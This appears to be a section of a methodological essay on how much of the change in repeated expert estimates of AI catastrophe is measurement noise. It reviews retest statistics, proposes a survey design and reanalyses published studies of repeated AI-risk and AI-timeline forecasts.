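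A mood that lasts from one wave to the next violates the assumption that noise is independent. Suppose experts' settled judgments never change and account for half of the variance in their answers. Each expert also has gloomy and cheerful spells that can span two neighbouring waves but never three, which adds 0.1 to the correlation between neighbouring waves. The correlations are again 0.6 between neighbouring waves and 0.5 between the first and third. Heise's formula still gives a reliability of 0.72 and a stability of 0.83, but the true values are 0.5 and 1, so an analyst using it would mistake passing moods for changes of mind. Memory can cause the same error if experts remember their last answer but not the one before it.

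A fourth wave would help tell these cases apart. Under Heise's assumptions, waves 1 and 4 should correlate at 0.42, but if moods explain the pattern, the correlation should be 0.5.

Three-wave estimates can also vary widely between samples, especially when stability is low, and small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly, as *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) showed with real and simulated data. In Valera's second example, with only 30 school pupils, one of the two attitude scales even had an estimated stability above 1 between the first two tests, which is impossible for a correlation.

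### Do changes last?

A related test is whether people who change their answer keep the new one. If somebody goes from 5% to 15% because of an argument they now accept, their next answer should be near 15%. If the change was noise, their next answer should be no closer to 15% than to 5%.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into a test for three-wave surveys. They predicted people's third answers from a weighted average of the first two. Equal weights suggest a settled judgment with temporary deviations, while more weight on the second answer suggests lasting change. If answers correlate at 0.6 between adjacent waves and 0.5 between the first and third, the best prediction puts about two thirds of the weight on the second answer.

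The later paper *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compared full statistical models of the two processes. It used 183 questions from three panels of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, with waves about two years apart. A few questions were missing from some panels, which left 536 datasets. The model with settled judgments and temporary deviations fitted better in 71% of them, and a model with lasting change fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. Gun ownership was one of only three questions for which the lasting-change model fitted better in every panel. This is reassuring about the method, because a change in gun ownership usually lasts.

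Vaisey and Kiley conclude that when someone changes an answer, we should assume by default that the change won't last. This default is probably too strong for AI, where experts have had a lot of new evidence to absorb in a few years. Most of Vaisey and Kiley's questions concern long-familiar matters such as religion, gender roles and civil liberties, and the lasting changes they found mostly followed major public events. Their method can also only detect signs that some people changed their minds for good, not measure how many did.

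### How much of a measured change is real?

Even reliable answers can give unreliable changes. Suppose that reliability is 0.8 in both waves, the answers correlate at 0.7 between waves, and the variance of the answers is 1 each time. The variance of the change is then 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. Each answer contributes 0.2 of noise variance, so noise accounts for 0.4. Only 0.2, a third of the total, comes from real differences in how much people's settled judgments moved. The general formula is

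reliability of change = (reliability − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves)

Subtracting a person's first answer from their second cancels most of their settled judgment but keeps the noise from both answers. The more stable people's views are, the larger the share of the measured change that is noise. If the correlation between waves were 0.8, equal to the reliability, all of the measured differences between people in how much they changed would be noise.

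An expert who goes from 5% to 15% has moved by 1.21 log-odds. If a third of the variance in experts' changes comes from real changes of mind, and the group's average hasn't moved, our best guess from the change alone is that about 0.4 log-odds of this expert's move is a change of mind. A change score with a reliability of one third can't correlate above 0.58 with anything, so a study of which experts became more worried, and why, would find only weak relationships even if it measured the causes perfectly.

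Small improvements in reliability greatly increase the share of the variance in changes that is real. With the same correlation of 0.7 between waves, raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would double that share from one third to two thirds. Researchers could also ask each question twice per wave and average the answers. If the noise in the two answers is independent, averaging halves the noise variance and raises the real share from one third to a half. A longer gap between waves also helps, because people's settled judgments have more time to change. In the example with three waves, the changes have a reliability of 0.30 over one interval and 0.44 over two.

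The reliability of change can be low even when experts have really changed their minds. If a breakthrough raised every expert's settled judgment by exactly 0.5 log-odds, the reliability of change would be zero, because any measured differences in how much they moved would be noise.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

All of these methods need many people. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that applies to one person's sequence of probabilities. The test relies on the fact that if someone starts with correct probabilities and updates by Bayes' theorem, their beliefs can move a lot only if, on average, they also become more certain.

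The test measures movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding the squares. Uncertainty at a probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Over any period, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), illustrates this with two coin flips. Before the first flip, the probability of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16. No uncertainty remains at the end, so uncertainty also falls by 3/16.

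The proof is short. If the probability goes from p to q, a little algebra shows that

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the average of q over everything that might happen next is p, because an expert who expected to be more worried next month would have reason to be more worried now. The right side therefore averages zero.

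Suppose an expert answers 10%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%. Each change is 0.1, which squared is 0.01, so movement over the four steps is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen, and all 0.04 of the movement is excess.

We can turn this into an estimate of noise. If each answer is a Bayesian belief plus independent noise, every squared change contains the noise variance of two answers. Noise lowers the expected uncertainty of every answer by the same amount, so it cancels out of the reduction. The expected excess is therefore twice the noise variance per step:

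noise variance = excess movement / (2 × number of steps)

For this expert, that is 0.04 / 8 = 0.005, so the noise standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. The ordinary standard deviation of the five answers is 5.5 points. The first is higher because perfectly alternating answers change more from one to the next than independent noise usually does, and five answers are too few for that to average out.

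### Why one sequence proves little

A perfectly rational Bayesian expert could also have given those five answers of 10%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%. Suppose that whenever the expert is at 10%, the next piece of news is equally likely to raise the estimate to 20% or lower it to zero. Whenever the expert is at 20%, the next piece of news has an 8 in 9 chance of lowering the estimate to 10% and a 1 in 9 chance of raising it to 100%. An expert who started at 10% would then give this sequence of answers about one time in five.

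Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian who starts at 10% on a question that eventually resolves has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. At 0.01 per step, our expert would need to move between 10% and 20% more than 160 times to exceed that limit. The limit is conservative, and averaging over many people gives a stronger test. But Augenblick and Rabin advise against using even the average unless the data contain a total movement of at least 3. Seventy-five experts who gave the same five answers as ours would supply that much.

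The problem is worse for small probabilities. An expert who alternates between 1% and 2% adds only 0.0001 per step, so reaching 3 would take 30,000 steps. Augenblick and Rabin note that the same logic works with entropy in place of p(1 − p). Entropy gives more weight to beliefs near certainty, so it should suit estimates of AI catastrophe better.

The equality also holds only on average over the different ways events could have gone, which is a harder problem. If an expert's estimate rises from 2% to 10% in four equal steps as the evidence mounts, movement is 0.0016 but uncertainty grows by 0.0704, so the excess is 0.072. The formula would then give a noise SD of 9.5 percentage points for answers that contain no noise. Across many unrelated questions, rises like this should balance against falls. But AI catastrophe is a single question, and every expert sees much the same news. If a thousand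 experts all became more worried for good reasons, their answers would still look noisy by this formula.

Augenblick and Rabin had far better data, from more than 3,400 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts showed 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Individual forecasters also differed consistently in this excess. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

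Noise could explain the whole excess if it had an SD of about 8 percentage points on average and 13 at a probability of 50%. Augenblick and Rabin considered that implausibly high for measurement error, but it looks ordinary compared with other evidence on repeated probabilities. The noise SD was 10 to 15 points in the Dutch survival answers, and 17 to 26 points at a probability of 50% in students' answers about the weather. But forecasters who were revising a number they remembered should be steadier than people who answer afresh, so noise may not explain the whole excess.

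### Overreaction can look like noise

The expert with the alternating answers might have had a reason for every change. Perhaps a mildly worrying test result one week justified moving from 10% to 11%, but the expert moved to 20%. A mildly reassuring result the next week then brought the expert back to 10%. The answers would be the same as before, but they would come from overreactions to real evidence.

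In Augenblick and Rabin's models, beliefs move too much when people overreact to news or neglect earlier evidence, and too little when they underreact or show confirmation bias. A noisy expert who underreacts could pass the test because the noise would offset the underreaction.

Overreaction seems especially likely with AI. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In most weeks, an expert who follows AI sees a lot of weak evidence about catastrophe and no strong evidence.

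The pattern of changes offers some help. If an expert's settled judgment is fixed and the noise is independent, a high answer tends to be followed by a lower one, and successive changes correlate at −0.5. Simple overreaction doesn't produce such a strong reversal, unless people correct themselves by the next time they answer. A better check is whether people who saw the same news moved in the same direction. Overreaction pushes them the same way, while occasion noise pushes each of them at random. That check requires the survey to find out what they saw. (Satopää and colleagues' method for separating information from noise needs known outcomes, so it is no use for this question.)

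### A retest for an AI survey

Researchers could separate most of these influences with a survey. They might ask a panel of AI experts on three occasions to estimate the probabilities of the same twenty events. The events should range from likely to very unlikely, and the question about AI catastrophe should appear somewhere in the middle of the list, with the same wording each time. A few questions should appear twice in the same sitting, far apart.

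The other questions help hide the repeats, but perhaps not very well. Van Meurs and Saris found that memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the questions in between were similar, and after 80 minutes when they were about other topics. Schwarz and colleagues saw no such decline over their shorter survey. The twenty events should therefore resemble each other, and those repeated within a sitting should be less striking than human extinction. After the last sitting, the researchers could ask people whether they remember their earlier answers and have them reproduce a few.

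Experts should be randomly assigned different gaps between sittings, say two weeks, six weeks or four months, so that the groups differ systematically only in the length of the gap. If the retest correlation falls as the gap grows, experts are probably updating their views. If it is unusually high at two weeks and then levels off, memory of the first answer is the more likely explanation.

After giving their probabilities, the experts should mark which recent AI developments on a list they had heard of, and report whether they had come across or thought of any new argument. The list could include one or two invented developments to catch people who tick everything. If experts who report nothing new change their answers as much as the others do, most of the change is noise. Like de Bresser's check on self-rated health, this one is imperfect, because people forget where a worry came from.

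Two control groups would be useful. One would answer for the first time at the second sitting, to show whether answering once changes later answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that it does for at least some questions. The other control group would read nothing about AI before the second sitting, while the rest of the panel reads a short briefing on AI risk. The briefed and unbriefed experts have the same occasion noise, so any extra variance in the briefed experts' changes comes from their different reactions to the briefing.

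Without that comparison, the briefing could seem to work even if it did nothing. At a retest correlation of 0.6, experts whose first answers were 2 log-odds above the average will be about 1.2 above it the next time, and experts who started below the average will move up toward it in the same way. A researcher might conclude that the briefing caused both shifts.

### Splitting the variance

When many people answer many questions on several occasions, researchers can use generalisability theory, an extension of test theory, to divide the variance of the answers among its sources. *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* points out that coefficient alpha, the most popular measure of reliability, can't detect inconsistency across occasions. Alpha compares answers from one sitting, so a bad mood that raises all of them looks like agreement.

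| Source of variance | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One expert gives high answers for every disaster | Lasting difference |
| Question | Everyone thinks a pandemic likelier than an asteroid strike | Difference between events |
| Person × question | One expert is unusually worried about AI on every occasion | Lasting difference |
| Occasion | Everyone's answers to all questions rise in July | Shared news or mood |
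| Question × occasion | Everyone's AI answers rise in July | Shared news about AI |
| Person × occasion | All of one expert's answers rise in July | Mostly noise |
| Person × question × occasion | Only one expert's AI answer rises in July | Noise or private updating |

Suppose the variances, in squared log-odds, are 0.7 between people, 0.5 for person × question, 0.1 for person × occasion and 0.3 for the last row. For a single question such as AI catastrophe, the lasting differences between experts then have a variance of 1.2 (0.7 + 0.5), and the other two terms add up to 0.4 (0.1 + 0.3). If all of the 0.4 is noise, reliability is 0.75 (1.2 / 1.6) and the noise SD is 0.63 log-odds.

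The repeats within a sitting help interpret the last row. If two answers to the same question on the same day show a noise variance of 0.2, then 0.2 of the 0.3 is momentary. The remaining 0.1 comes from something that lasts through a sitting but not until the next, such as a new argument about AI or a passing worry about it. The variances alone can't distinguish a new argument from a passing worry, but the experts' reports of what they had read and thought might.

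### How many people?

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for three quantities, assuming answers in log-odds are normally distributed. The columns use a retest correlation of 0.6, a noise SD of 0.61 log-odds, and the three-wave reliability of 0.72 from the earlier example.

| Experts | Retest correlation | Noise SD | Three-wave reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.09 |
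| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.83 |

A sample of 50 experts can show that answers are neither perfectly consistent nor random, but little more. The three-wave reliability estimate from a sample that small could exceed 1. With 400 experts, the retest correlation is fairly precise, but the three-wave reliability estimate is still less certain than a retest correlation from 200.

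Detecting a decline in the retest correlation over time is even harder. If reliability is 0.72 and stability is 0.83 per half-year, the correlation should be 0.71 after two weeks and 0.64 after four months. Splitting 400 experts among three retest gaps leaves about 130 in each group, and a difference of 0.07 is then no larger than its standard error. A survey of that size would need to use gaps of a year or more, or pool many questions. An existing panel in which AI experts answered the same question in several waves could supply the longer gaps, if each person's answers were kept.

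A researcher who can recruit only 50 experts should ask each of them more times. If the experts' settled judgments do not change, five answers from each of 50 people measure the noise SD about as precisely as two answers from each of 200. The reliability estimate would remain uncertain, because there would still be only 50 experts to compare.

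## What do repeated estimates about AI show?

Nobody seems to have published a study in which people estimated the probability of AI catastrophe twice, a few weeks apart, with no attempt to change their minds in between. In the closest studies, participants encountered arguments between their answers, answered again only after months or years, or estimated something other than catastrophe.

The shortest gap between repeated estimates is about an hour, in Kestin and Soares's (2026) *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked an audience for the probability of extinction before and after a talk on the subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts rate AI risks over three rounds. The tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe followed the same forecasters over several months.

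On other questions about AI, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI researchers again after three years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, repeated one of its first questions in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

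| Study | Who answered | Gap | What they estimated | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 members of an audience | About an hour | Extinction or similar disempowerment | A talk, a discussion and questions |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters and risk specialists | Four months | Catastrophe and extinction | Debate with people who disagreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Three rounds in late 2025 | Harm from 24 AI risks within five years | Sight of other experts' answers and reasons |
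| Zhang and colleagues | 49 AI researchers | 3 to 3.5 years | When machines will outdo workers at every task | AI progress from 2016 to 2019 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 68 AI researchers | 3 to 3.5 years | How good or bad that will be for humanity | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 264 experts and superforecasters | Nine months | AI's impact on society by 2040 | AI progress from mid-2025 to spring 2026 |

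In every row, the changes mix occasion noise with changes of mind, and the published results don't let us separate them.

### Before and after a talk about extinction

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

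Of the 89 people Kestin and Soares could match, 54 (61%) chose the same band again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine moved up and nobody moved down. If each of those nine had been as likely to move down as up, the chance of all nine moving up would be 1 in 512. The event evidently changed some answers, but it is much harder to tell how many of the 35 changes were noise.

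Counting the six falls as noise gives only a rough estimate that noise also caused six of the rises. Six would be too low if the event cancelled some downward noise, which it probably did, because the talk could push a person's answer back up when it would otherwise have slipped a band by chance. Kestin's counterarguments may also have persuaded a few people that the risk was smaller, which would make six too high.

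The bands hide some changes and exaggerate others. Someone who went from 4% to 0.1% would have stayed in the lowest band despite a change of 3.7 in log-odds, while a move from 59% to 61%, a change of 0.08, would have counted as a rise.

Even so, 61% is a high share of people to choose the same band twice. Someone whose settled judgment is 50%, and who works out both answers afresh, would do so 47% of the time if their noise SD were 0.45 log-odds, the bottom of the range suggested by the Dutch survival surveys. With a noise SD of 0.7, the figure would be 33%. People with lower or higher estimates would repeat their band more often, because the bands away from the middle are wider in log-odds. Memory probably explains part of the repetition too, since few people forget which of seven options they picked an hour ago.

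Social pressure, as well as the arguments, could have raised people's estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a case for extinction might have felt they should report a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. They also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), and regard this as a sign of real updating. The correlation is evidence against pure noise, but someone who wanted to agree with the speaker might have raised both their estimate and their stated confidence.

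A control group would have helped with most of this. If a similar audience had answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture, their changes would have shown the combined effect of noise, memory and being asked twice. Kestin and Soares could then have compared the two audiences. They would still have had to account for missing answers, since 40 people answered only before the event and 24 only after. If people who disliked the argument left early, the group that answered both times contains too many who were persuaded.

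Of the ten people in the audience who called themselves experts, eight kept their band and two moved down. This sample is too small to show whether experts have steadier views, because the underlying share who would keep their band could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### When forecasters see each other's answers

In the tournament, four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. This is evidence of how hard people are to persuade, but not of how noisy their forecasts are, because a group's forecast can stay the same while its members' forecasts move in opposite directions. Comparing each participant's first and last forecasts would be more useful, but would probably still understate the noise, because the forecasters were revising earlier numbers rather than answering afresh.

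Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They counted harm as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold than in most AI catastrophe estimates. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause harm at that level within five years.

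Revisions between Delphi rounds are hard to interpret. Suppose an expert whose settled judgment is 8% happens to answer 3% in the first round, then sees that the others average 8% and switches to 8%. This looks like conformity, but the expert has only corrected a noisy first answer. Another expert who sincerely believes 3% might make the same change out of deference. The study's data are public, so other researchers may be able to trace individual revisions, but the revisions alone wouldn't distinguish these two experts.

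### A retest of language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a same-day retest of AI extinction estimates, with language models as the respondents. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the same extinction question, without the clause about unimpeded companies. Each model was queried five times at each of its reasoning settings. Each run started with no record of the others, so memory could not make the answers more consistent, a condition that is almost impossible to achieve with people.

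Reliability was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. At their default settings, the models' averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, which implies that the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 4 points. For estimates around 10%, 4 points is a little over 0.4 log-odds, close to the lower estimate for people.

The reliability of a single answer is low mainly because the models agree so closely with one another. Kauk compared the models with 1,321 AI researchers, whose answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 23 points. If the researchers' answers also contained 4 points of noise, their reliability would be 0.97.

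The models' noise comes largely from random word sampling, and Kauk also shuffled the answer options to a second question in every run, so these results aren't evidence about how noisy people's estimates are. They do show that this question is easy to retest on respondents that can repeat it without boredom.

Retesting people would not be very expensive either. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a retest of a questionnaire about how critically people use AI, with 92 people retested after one week and 122 after two. The one-week group came from a university's pool of research participants, and the researchers also recruited for the two-week group through a Telegram channel that advertises psychology experiments.

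LEAP already has a question suitable for a retest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute has reported one round of answers. It could get the missing retest by asking some of the panelists the same question again a few weeks later.

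### When will machines outdo human workers?

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability have a slightly longer history of repeated measurement. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey of AI researchers. They got 84 responses and could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from 2016. They believed they were the first to ask the same respondents again for a forecast of AI progress.

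The question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The date by which the group gave it a 50% chance of existing moved from 2062 to 2076. In such a small group, the shift was not statistically significant (p was about 0.1).

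The supplement shows that the shift came from only some of the 49. Both times, the same 22 people gave probabilities for fixed periods, and the other 27 gave the number of years until fixed probabilities.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Probability within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Probability within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
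| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |

The first group became more sceptical (p = 0.03). Their probabilities should have risen slightly if their views had stayed the same, because forty years from 2019 ends three years later than forty years from 2016. The second group hardly changed (p = 0.86). The fourteen-year shift is therefore weak evidence that researchers in general had changed their minds, because both groups should have moved if researchers had concluded from news about AI that the technology was further away.

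Converting probabilities to dates also magnifies changes, so ordinary noise in a 40-year probability can become a difference of decades in the date. If the chance is the same each year, a 22% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within about 112 years, while a 10% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within about 263. Zhang and colleagues used more flexible curves, but these also had to extend well beyond the periods people were asked about.

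The supplement gives averages and medians for the matched researchers' dates but no individual changes, so we can't calculate a retest correlation or a noise SD. We can't estimate them from the averages either. Among the 27 who gave years, the average time until a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years to 625, while the median rose from 97 to 100. A single answer of 300,000 years could account for nearly all of the fall in the average. Using logarithms in any reanalysis of the individual answers would reduce the effect of such outliers.

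### How large will AI's impact be?

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They scored these outcomes from 2 to −2 and calculated each person's expected score. Sixty-eight people answered in both years.

Their average score changed by only −0.006, but the standard errors in the supplement reveal that individuals moved a good deal. The average in 2016 was 0.478, with a standard error of 0.086. Multiplying that by √68 gives a standard deviation of 0.71 for the scores. The standard error of the average change was 0.092, so the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.76. If scores were equally spread in both years, then

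variance of the changes = 2 × variance of the scores × (1 − retest correlation)

0.58 = 2 × 0.50 × (1 − retest correlation)

This gives a retest correlation of about 0.43. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the average person's answer changed by about 0.6, a hundred times as much as the group average did.

The correlation of 0.43 is rough. With 68 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.6. If the 2019 scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.71, the correlation would be 0.34 or 0.50, respectively. The correlation also reflects both the reliability of the researchers' answers and the stability of their settled judgments. Reliability would be 0.43 if those judgments hadn't changed at all in three years, and 0.61 if the judgments in the two years correlated at 0.7.

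This score is also a poor measure of changes in catastrophe estimates. A researcher could have raised their estimate of disaster from 2% to 10% by moving eight percentage points from "on balance bad" to "extremely bad", and their score would have dropped by only 0.08. The published results for "extremely bad" are medians for everyone who answered, 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019, so they don't show how the 68 people's estimates changed.

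The LEAP question used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. They answered in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

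The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

These percentages give a rough idea of how far individuals moved. If the changes were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels would put 26% of people beyond one level. If all of that variation were noise, the noise in each estimate would have an SD of about 0.6 levels. The noise would be smaller if some of the variation came from real differences in how people changed their minds.

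The panelists had largely seen the same news, so movement in both directions suggests noise. If that news had persuaded nearly everyone that AI would matter more, few people would have lowered their answers by more than a whole level. About 29 did, while about 40 raised theirs by that much. A gap that size would not be unusual if each large move were equally likely to go up or down.

But people can interpret the same news differently. One panelist might see a more capable model as evidence that AI will transform society by 2040. Another might have expected even faster progress. A third might have changed jobs and learned how slowly companies adopt new software. All three would have good reasons to change their forecasts, but the average might hardly move.

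The averages also rose by more than independent noise would explain. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, so the average over 264 people has a standard error of about 0.05, and the rises were at least 0.20. The panel as a whole therefore updated, and each person's change mixes that shared update with personal changes of mind and noise, in unknown proportions. Panelists also had different information depending on when they answered the second survey. Those who answered in April hadn't seen the result that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published on 8 May for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was about twice the previous best.

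The figure of 74% may overstate how steady the panelists were, because one level is a large change. Someone who moved 20 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10 would raise their expected level by only 0.4. They would count among the 74%, even though they now thought AI's impact was much more likely to be comparable to the rise of humans.

The changes in people's most likely level are ambiguous for a similar reason. The share of matched experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. As few as 15% of the experts could have switched to or from level 8, if nobody left it, or as many as 91%, if all of the original 38% left and a different 53% replaced them.

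### A misleading name in the LEAP reports

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first report, divides the total variation in forecasts about equally between disagreement among experts and "within-individual uncertainty". The second term refers to the width of the forecast that a person gives on one occasion, so it doesn't measure occasion noise.

The calculation adds two variances:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

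Most of the occasion noise ends up in the second part, the disagreement between experts. If an expert's central forecast is 30 one month and 40 the next for no reason, whichever number the survey records adds to the apparent disagreement with colleagues. Suppose each part has a variance of 100, and noise in the central forecasts accounts for 30 of the second 100. The lasting disagreement between experts then has a variance of only 70. Researchers would have to ask the same experts again to measure the noise.

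### How wording changes the answer

Even a perfectly consistent person can appear to change their mind if the question changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts, which gave different people different versions of the extinction question.

| What would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
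|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version's median is twice the first's. It should get the lowest answers, or at least no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a specific route makes the disaster easier to picture. Round numbers probably exaggerate the difference, because many people answer exactly 5% or 10% and a modest shift can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only a fifth.

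The gap between 5% and 10% is 0.75 log-odds, slightly more than our higher estimate of the noise SD. If an expert answered the first version in January and the third in July, a reader could easily mistake the effect of the wording for growing alarm.

The format of the answer can matter as much. Zhang and colleagues' main 2019 survey of 289 new respondents also used both formats. People who gave a number of years for fixed probabilities put the even-odds date much closer than people who gave probabilities for fixed periods. Zhang and colleagues describe the first group's timelines as 57% shorter, but the coefficient was −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which makes them 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

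The matched researchers' forecasts of specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, are also hard to compare, because the question's wording changed. In 2016 the researchers estimated when each milestone would be "feasible". In 2019 they estimated when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which can only come later. Among those who gave years, the dates moved later (p = 0.04), but there is no way to tell how much of the shift came from the new wording.

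A question that leaves an assumption open can also create real occasion noise. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's catastrophe question, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly, a difference of 1.7 log-odds. An expert with those views who gets a question that doesn't mention speed should weigh the two cases by how likely each is. If they instead picture slow progress on half of all occasions and rapid progress on the other half, and answer accordingly, their noise SD is 0.85 log-odds. Specifying the speed in the question would remove that source of noise.

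Complicated questions can cause a similar problem. LEAP wanted forecasts that it could eventually score, so it asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this differs from asking how likely each kind of progress is, and that respondents probably misread the question.

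Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance and expects nearly everyone to recognise it if it happens. They would answer 40% if they read the question as asking for the probability, but close to zero if they read it as asking for the most likely share of the panel choosing "rapid". Someone who switched readings between surveys could give two very different answers without changing their mind about AI. LEAP's team corrected the wording of its report after the criticism but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

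### Stable medians and unstable people

The median probability that AI researchers give to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 2% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, and 5% in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The general extinction question also had a median of 5% in both 2022 and 2023. These similar medians don't show whether individual researchers have held the same view for years, since a median can stay the same while individual estimates change.

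A stable median doesn't show that individual experts gave stable answers. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% one year. The next year they give the same five numbers, but each number comes from a different expert. The median is still 5% and the overall distribution is unchanged, although nobody has repeated their answer. In the real surveys, most respondents were also different each time. The best evidence we have on this point comes from the 68 researchers who rated AI's impact in both 2016 and 2019. Their average rating barely changed, but their individual ratings correlated at only about 0.4.

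A stable median can hide a real change in the group. Suppose 40% of researchers answer 2% or less, 20% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer more than 5%. If nearly a quarter of those above 5% then lower their answers to 2% or less, so that 49% are in the lowest group and 31% in the highest, the median is still 5%. If another 2% of researchers drop from 5% to 2%, the median falls to 2%, and it looks as though the typical researcher's estimate has more than halved.

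Ezra Karger, who helped run the forecasting tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he hopes to track how people's beliefs about these risks change. Repeated surveys of new samples of people can track a group's beliefs, but to learn whether individual members' estimates are steady, researchers have to link each person's answers across surveys and publish how far they moved, preferably in log-odds and with the exact wording each person saw.

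## How much noise is left after many answers are combined?

The simplest way to reduce the noise in an expert's estimate is to ask for it several times and average the answers. If the noise is independent each time, averaging k answers divides the noise variance by k and leaves the differences between experts' settled judgments as they were. The reliability of the average is therefore

reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

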